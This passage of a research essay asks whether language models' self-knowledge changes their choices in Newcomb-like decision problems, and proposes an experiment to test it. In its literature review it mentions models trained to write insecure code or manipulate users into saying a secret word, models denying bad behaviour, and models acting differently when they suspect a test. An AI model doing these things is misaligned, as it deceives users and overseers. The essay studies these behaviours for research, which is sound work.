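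Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced this behavioural self-awareness in open models. They trained separate models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, and to steer a user into saying a secret word. The trained behaviour was described correctly in all the tested responses for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 56% to 66% for the word game. They got these results by training a very small set of added weights in a single layer.

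Researchers could also produce nearly the same self-descriptions with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern they add to a model's internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar result as a sign that models detect their propensities partly by introspection. But a vector that pushes a model towards the idea of risk could change both its choices and its answer to a question like "risk or safety?" without the model detecting anything about itself. The vectors were also specific to one kind of behaviour. Vectors from the risk setting produced correct self-descriptions of insecure coding only about 20% of the time.

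A model's self-descriptions can also follow its disposition when further training changes it back. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness correlated with their measured harmfulness at 0.79.

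Self-ratings matched behaviour less well after the second round of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness in the trivia models fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues measured harmfulness by the worst of ten responses to each question. Still, the smaller models' self-ratings fell much more than their harmfulness did. Evidently, a model's self-ratings can reflect the direction of a change without accurately reflecting its size.

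### Open questions and side effects

Models are much worse at describing their trained habits when the question doesn't specify what kind of behaviour to look for. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have particular habits, then asked them general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models of three sizes correctly described their trained habits less than 10% of the time, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. These results don't contradict those of Betley and colleagues, because a question about lotteries already identifies the relevant trait.

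Shenoy and colleagues then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small set of added weights that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. With the adapter, accuracy on new habits ranged from 38% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 77% for the largest. The adapter worked less well on habits that the original model had before the adapter's training. In two tests, models reported these habits 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same habits later. Adapters may therefore be better at detecting a recent change in a model's choices than a disposition it has had all along.

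An attitude towards CDT would probably be a side effect of training rather than its aim, as it was for Kimi. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. They measured whether each had become more or less willing than its original version to comply with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report the change. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and safety categories absent from their training data. A similar adapter might detect a shift towards CDT, but complying with harmful requests is very different from choosing against a copy.

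Adapters also don't give the original model self-knowledge. The model with the added weights produces the description, so the original model responds to the dilemma without it unless someone puts it in the prompt.

### When self-descriptions and choices separate

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a model's choices can leave its self-description almost unchanged. The study applied steering vectors to four open models and compared each vector's effect with that of random vectors. The models answered two personality questionnaires and did two gambling tasks, one in which they turned over cards and one in which they pumped up a balloon that might burst.

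| Source of the steering vector | Clear effects on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own risky and cautious choices | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 tests | Clear in 31 of 40 tests |

Vectors from direct instructions, such as telling the model to take maximum risks, affected both its choices and its self-descriptions. But they kept only 32% of their effect on choices after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. The researchers could also make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by combining a vector that changed choices with one that changed self-descriptions.

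The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Betley and colleagues'. The vectors from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other gambling task. They probably encoded a habit such as turning over more cards, which is unlikely to make a model describe itself as a risk-taker on a general questionnaire. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on many explicit choices between lotteries, which may teach something closer to a general preference for risk.

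Kimi's stated views changed along with its choices, but endorsing CDT isn't the same as predicting that it will defect. Researchers would have to separately measure a model's choices, its predictions of those choices and its preferred decision theory.

### Training a model on its own record

Researchers might try to keep a model's self-description current by training the model on a record of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models and found that it improved some forecasts but also changed the behaviour the models were forecasting. Suppose a model cooperates in 70% of runs, and training teaches it to report this rate. If the same training lowers the rate to 50%, the reported rate is out of date. The researchers would have to measure the behaviour again, and perhaps repeat the process until the report and the behaviour agreed.

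The improvements were also limited to the kind of forecast the models were trained on. Training on rates across a type of situation improved forecasts of those rates, but not forecasts based on the exact test questions. Training on single prompts helped models predict their answers to single prompts, but not their broader dispositions. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did adjust their forecasts when that behaviour changed, but the experiment mostly concerned properties of short answers.

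An EDT agent that still trusts an outdated record will defect against a copy that samples independently, just as an overconfident one would.

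## Experiments that could tell the four views apart

A limited literature search found no study that changes what a language model knows about itself and then measures its choices in Newcomb-like problems. Binder and colleagues changed models' self-knowledge through training, but their closest test measured coordination between copies, and the training brought no clear benefit. Kundu and colleagues measured choices in Newcomb-like problems and varied the similarity score, the payoffs and the wording, but not what a model knew about its own habits. Related psychology experiments on people suggest what a study of models would have to control for.

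### People who act for good news

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. Thirty-eight undergraduates each held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then exercised, heard a short lecture and tried the cold water again. The lecture, whose claims the researchers had invented, described two types of heart, one of which brings a longer and healthier life. Half the students heard that people with the healthy type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard the opposite.

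On the second attempt, students who thought endurance was a good sign kept their arms in the water about 12 seconds longer on average. Those who thought it was a bad sign took their arms out about 8 seconds sooner. Enduring cold water can't change the health of anyone's heart, so the test has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, and the students acted as a simple EDT agent would. They may also have wanted to look healthy to the researchers, which would be an ordinary causal reason to act this way.

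The researchers then asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose. Dean (2023) reports in *Self-Deception In Psychology* that 29 denied it and 9 admitted it, though many of the 9 said that the water had changed temperature. About 60% of the deniers believed they had the healthy heart, compared with 20% of the others. In an account from the Stanford University News Service, Tversky calls this denial an essential step towards concluding that one is healthy.

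The tickle defence explains why denial would matter. A student who knows that they held out to get a good result already knows what produced the long time, so the time is no evidence about their heart. But the comparison only weakly supports the causal view. If the percentages stand for 17 of 29 and 2 of 9, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also didn't control which students noticed their own motive, and asked them about it only after they had acted.

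Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the deniers needn't have hidden anything from themselves. Wanting a good result could make someone hold out longer even if they never believed, consciously or unconsciously, that they were trying to. A language model that denies a motive might likewise be unaware of it rather than suppressing that knowledge. A study of models therefore needs a measure of self-knowledge that doesn't depend on how a model explains a single choice.

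The second experiment by Quattrone and Tversky resembles a dilemma with many copies. They gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Students could imagine that by voting they would induce like-minded people to vote too, but only under one of the theories. More students said they would vote under that theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

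People may act this way only when they have some room for doubt. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, asked participants to track dots as quickly as they could and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Across four experiments, participants deceived themselves only when feedback on their performance was vague rather than precise. Sloman and colleagues suggest that vagueness lets people treat an act they chose as something they observed about themselves. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, add that people divide their belief between two explanations of an act, free choice and causes outside their conscious control, and adjust how much they believe each one to suit themselves.

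Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* reports four experiments supporting the idea that people treat their choices as interventions, as CDT requires, so the findings above don't mean that people generally reason evidentially. The cold-water students may have been an exception because they couldn't easily tell effort from tolerance. An experiment on models should therefore include an exact explanation of how the predictor works, and vary how precisely the model's habits are described.

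### Whether awareness removes the motive

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) shows how someone could keep acting to get good news about themselves while fully aware of doing so. In its model, a person values an act for its ordinary payoff plus λ times the value of what the act reveals about them, where λ is the weight they put on good news. The act can reveal only what the person can't discover by introspection.

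They tested the model on 85 Princeton students, who sorted 100 unfamiliar Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like". The students later saw the same characters in a new order and had to guess each character's category before it appeared, then classify it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. If a guess was wrong, a student could reclassify the character to match it, but this couldn't make the guess correct and would probably lose the two cents for classification.

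The researchers offered a $40 bonus to the three best performers in each group. One group competed to classify accurately and the other to guess accurately.

| Bonus for | Changed a classification to match the guess | Changed a classification away from the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying accurately | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Guessing accurately | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

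Changes away from the guess measure ordinary inconsistency, so the last column estimates self-deception. That estimate more than doubled when students had more reason to hope their guesses were right. An experiment with hypothetical payoffs might have missed much of this effect.

In the model, a fully aware person trusts their own reassuring statements less but may still make them. Suppose a correct guess is worth *a*, a correct classification is worth *c*, and the evidence clearly shows that the guess was wrong. If the person admits this, they become certain the guess was wrong. If they always confirm their guesses, they learn nothing from confirming and still see a 50% chance that the guess was right. Confirming therefore preserves good news worth λ × *a*/2 but loses *c*, so they confirm whenever λ is greater than 2*c*/*a*.

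A person who knows their motive can thus still choose evidentially, contrary to a simple reading of the tickle defence. Eells would reply that this person still lacks access to the belief that matters. A study of models should therefore distinguish between knowing that one tends to act on evidence and knowing one's disposition in the problem at hand.

A false self-image can also survive some contrary feedback. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, participants who had been able to cheat on a first test overestimated their scores on the next two, where they had no answers to copy. The gap between predicted and actual scores was 0.73 standard deviations on the second test, 0.35 on the third, and no longer statistically significant by the fourth. Feedback between choices could similarly teach a model about itself, so researchers should withhold it until the experiment ends.

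### Changing what a model knows about itself

The design proposed here has six arms, each of which gives a model different knowledge about itself before it faces the same problems.

| Arm | Training or added text |
|---|---|
| No change | An irrelevant fact about the model's earlier runs |
| Self-prediction | Training to forecast its own answers to unrelated prompts |
| Cross-prediction | Equal training to forecast another model's answers |
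| True rate | How often the model took one box in this story |
| False rate | A misleading rate for the model in this story |
| Another model's rate | How often a different, named model took one box in this story |

The cross-prediction arm adapts the control used by Binder and colleagues, who addressed the second model as "you" while training it on the first model's answers. That was harmless for their purpose, but here it could give the second model false beliefs about itself, so the training prompts should name the first model instead.

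Cross-prediction might also improve a model's forecasts of itself, because AI assistants share many habits. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's. Researchers should therefore measure how well the models in each arm predict themselves. If self-prediction training doesn't make forecasts more accurate in the dilemmas, unchanged choices would not be evidence for or against any of the four views.

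Researchers could convey the false rate without lying by choosing which real runs to show the model. If a model took one box in 80 of 100 runs, they could show it ten runs in which it took one box only twice. In the true-rate arm, they would show it ten representative runs, including eight in which it took one box. To test whether vagueness matters for models as it does for people, researchers could replace the figures in half the prompts with a phrase such as "you usually take one box".

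### Four ways to fill the box

In every problem, a model can take either a closed box that may hold 100 points or that box plus a guaranteed 30 points. Four versions differ in what determines whether the closed box is full.

In the first, the predictor uses an earlier test. Researchers run the model on stories without any record in its prompt, then choose equal numbers of stories in which it takes one box in about 80% of runs and in about 20% of runs. The predictor fills the box in the 80% stories and leaves it empty in the 20% stories. As in Neal's numerical example, this predictor is right 80% of the time after either choice, so the evidential gap is 0.6. Finding enough stories may take a lot of pretesting, because models nearly always take one box when they recognise the puzzle.

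In the second version, the predictor runs a copy of the model on the same prompt the model will see, including the record, and with the same random seed. It then reverses the copy's answer in a random 20% of cases. This predictor is also right 80% of the time, whichever choice the model makes. Without the shared seed, the copy would sample independently, and the model's knowledge of its own rate would close the gap here too.

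In the third version, the choice causes the outcome. A program fills the box after the model answers, with probability 0.8 if the model took one box and 0.2 if it took both. In the fourth, a coin toss determines whether the box is filled, so the choice and the outcome are independent.

| What fills the box | Gap without a record | Gap with a true record | EDT's choice as the record is added | CDT's choice |
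|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier test | 0.6 | About 0.001 | One box, then both | Both |
| A copy run on this prompt | 0.6 | 0.6 | One box | Both |
| The model's own act | 0.6 | 0.6 | One box | One box |
| A coin toss | 0 | 0 | Both | Both |

With a gap of 0.6, an EDT reasoner values taking one box at 80 points and taking both at 20 + 30 = 50. A record of eight one-boxing runs out of ten is 4,096 times as likely if the earlier test filled the box as if it left the box empty. After reading that record, the model can be nearly sure the box is full, so taking both is worth almost 130 points and taking one almost 100. FDT gives the same advice as EDT in all four versions, so this design can't separate those two theories.

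The predictor should make real forecasts, and researchers should score every choice by what the box held. They should also tell the model the predictor's accuracy for each choice separately, not just overall. Suppose a model takes one box in 95% of runs and the predictor always forecasts one box. The predictor is right 95% of the time, but the box is full just as often when the model takes two boxes as when it takes one. Neal avoids this problem by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two.

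He also requires participants to care only about their own winnings in the current round. In the second version, this stops a CDT reasoner from taking one box in case it is the predictor's copy. The instructions should therefore tell each run to maximise only its own points. A model might ignore them, so experimenters should check its reasoning for any mention of being the copy.

### Five measurements

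The most basic measure is the share of runs in which the model takes one box. Researchers should start a fresh session for each run so that the model can't repeat its last answer.

To measure self-prediction error, researchers would ask the model in separate sessions how often it takes one box in each story, then compare its answer with its actual rate in that arm. They could also ask in which of two stories it takes one box more often. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, these comparisons correlated with behaviour at 0.22, much better than direct reports, partly because some models almost always denied behaving badly when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how well a perfect predictor could score given the sampling noise in the measured rates, because without that ceiling noisy data could be mistaken for poor self-knowledge.

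In other sessions, experimenters would ask the model how likely the box is to be full if it takes one box, and how likely if it takes both. The difference between the two probabilities is the model's *stated gap*.

Next, researchers would vary the sure amount to find the amount at which the model switches to taking both boxes. An EDT reasoner switches when the sure amount equals 100 times the gap, which is 60 points when the gap is 0.6. A CDT reasoner takes both boxes for any positive amount, except in the version where its act fills the box. Changing the amount may also change how often the model takes one box, so researchers would have to recheck the predictor's accuracy at each amount.

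The stated gap and the switching amount together can distinguish doubt about the predictor from doubt about EDT, which choices alone can't do. A model that divides its confidence between EDT and CDT switches at 100 × gap × *c* points, where *c* is its confidence in EDT. If it switches at 30 points, the gap could be 0.3 with full confidence in EDT, or 0.6 with equal confidence in both theories. The stated gap shows which explanation fits, provided that it reflects the belief the model used to choose.

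The last measure is how much money the model loses to a seller who predicts its choices in the adversarial offer with an option to decline. One seller would see only a log of the model's choices, and another would also see the model's predictions about itself. If the second seller makes no more money than the first, the model's self-knowledge isn't what makes it exploitable.

### What each view predicts

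The table shows what should happen as a model's self-knowledge improves.

| Measure | Causal view | Evidential view | Exploitation view | Inconsistency view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, earlier test | Falls | Rises | Either direction | Changes no more than with rewording |
| One-boxing, copy on this prompt | Stays the same | Rises | Either direction | Changes no more than with rewording |
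| Self-prediction error | Lower error goes with less one-boxing in the earlier-test version | Lower error goes with more one-boxing | Lower error goes with larger losses | Unrelated to choices |
| Stated gap | Narrows in the earlier-test version only | Widens | Either direction | Doesn't match choices |
| Switching amount | Falls towards 0 in the earlier-test version only | Rises | Either direction | Varies with wording |
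| Loss to a seller | No clear change | No clear change | Rises | No consistent change |

The true-rate arm is the best test of the causal view. A true record should reduce one-boxing when the predictor used an earlier test, but not when it ran a copy on the same prompt. This prediction applies only to models that already act on the gap. A model that takes both boxes in every version except the causal one is following CDT, so it makes no evidential choices that the record could reduce.

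Self-prediction training is a better test of the evidential view, because Meulemans and colleagues' theory is about agents that predict themselves and others with the same beliefs. If self-prediction training increases one-boxing but cross-prediction training doesn't, learning to predict itself has probably made the model treat its act as evidence. Both views could succeed, the causal view in the true-rate arm and the evidential view in the training arm.

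Researchers need several wordings of each story to test the inconsistency view, so that they can compare the effect of self-knowledge with the differences in choices between wordings that should be equivalent. If a record changes choices by 15 percentage points but renaming the boxes does too, the change is weak evidence that self-knowledge matters.

None of the views predicts that better self-knowledge will change choices in the coin-toss version or in the version where the act fills the box. If choices do change, the added text or training has probably affected something else, such as the model's arithmetic or its willingness to take risks.

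### How many samples are enough

Suppose the model takes one box in 50% of runs in the no-change arm, and researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent samples needed in each arm is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

A slightly more exact formula gives 170 samples per arm, which would also be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 35%. With only ten per arm, the experiment would detect a change of this size about one time in ten.

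Samples that share a story aren't independent, because the model tends to respond the same way to the same story. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of samples per story and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between stories. If half the stories have a rate of 80% and the other half 20%, ρ is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. With ten samples per story, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24, and each arm needs about 720 samples from 72 or 73 stories.

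Using the same stories in every arm would reduce this number considerably, since researchers could compare each story with itself across arms. Sampling one story hundreds of times would not help in the same way, because it would give a precise answer about that story but almost no information about others.

The main test of the causal view needs more data because it compares the record's effect in the earlier-test version with its effect in the copy version. If the record lowers one-boxing from 50% to 35% in the first and leaves it at 50% in the second, detecting the difference takes about 340 independent samples in each of the four conditions. Comparing the five other arms with the no-change arm creates five chances of a false positive. Lowering the significance level to 1% for each comparison raises the basic requirement from 170 samples to about 250.

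### Confounds and their remedies

A model that recognises Newcomb's problem may repeat an answer it has read. Researchers can make this less likely by using new stories that avoid the words "box" and "predictor", such as one about a supplier that stocks a warehouse after forecasting an order. They should also include sure amounts at which the familiar answer, taking one option, is wrong. With a gap of 0.6 and a sure 80 points, EDT values one option at 80 and both at 100, so a model that still takes one is probably repeating a remembered answer. Afterwards, researchers could ask the model in a new session whether each story resembles a known puzzle, and analyse the ones it doesn't recognise separately.

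Even with new stories, a model may defer by choosing what it thinks experts or researchers prefer. The prompt should ask the model to try to earn points, without asking which choice is rational. To measure any remaining deference, half the prompts in each arm could mention that some specialists favour the first option, and the other half that some favour the second. Both statements are true of Newcomb's problem. If the model's choices follow the opinion it reads, researchers can estimate how strongly it defers and whether a record of past choices has a similar effect.

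A model might also copy the rate in its prompt, taking one box because it usually did so in the record. The false-rate arm can distinguish copying from evidential reasoning when the predictor used an earlier test. A model that copies will take one box more often after seeing eight one-boxing runs out of ten and less often after seeing two. An EDT reasoner will take both boxes in either case, because the box is almost certainly full given the first record and almost certainly empty given the second. Copying should also appear in the coin-toss version, where the record is irrelevant, and perhaps when the same figure describes another model.

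Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, much as the cold-water students may have been trying to impress the researchers. Random assignment protects comparisons between arms only if every arm makes the model equally suspicious. A sentence about a hundred earlier runs is an obvious sign of an experiment, so the no-change arm should contain a similar sentence about something irrelevant, such as how often the model's answers began with a particular word. Researchers could also place the choices inside ordinary work, for example by having an agent order computing time from a supplier that forecasts demand. They could also check whether the effect differs between runs where the model's reasoning mentions a test and runs where it doesn't.

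Side effects of training are the hardest confound to remove. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports effects on several kinds of behaviour, including how often models answered "I don't know". The share that models claimed in a negotiation shifted in the same direction in 14 of 15 comparisons. Training a model to describe itself could similarly change how it bargains or cooperates for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

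The cross-prediction arm controls for the general effects of forecasting practice, but not for the effects of training on the model's own answers. Researchers should therefore measure each trained model's choices again before telling it any rate or filling any box based on an earlier test. They could also give each model DTBench before and after training to see whether its understanding of decision theory or its stated preference has changed.

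Each training arm also needs several separately trained models. Thousands of answers from one model give a precise estimate of what that training run did, but another run with the same data in a different order might have a different effect. The sample sizes above are enough for the arms that change only the prompt, but for the training arms researchers would first have to measure how much results vary between runs.
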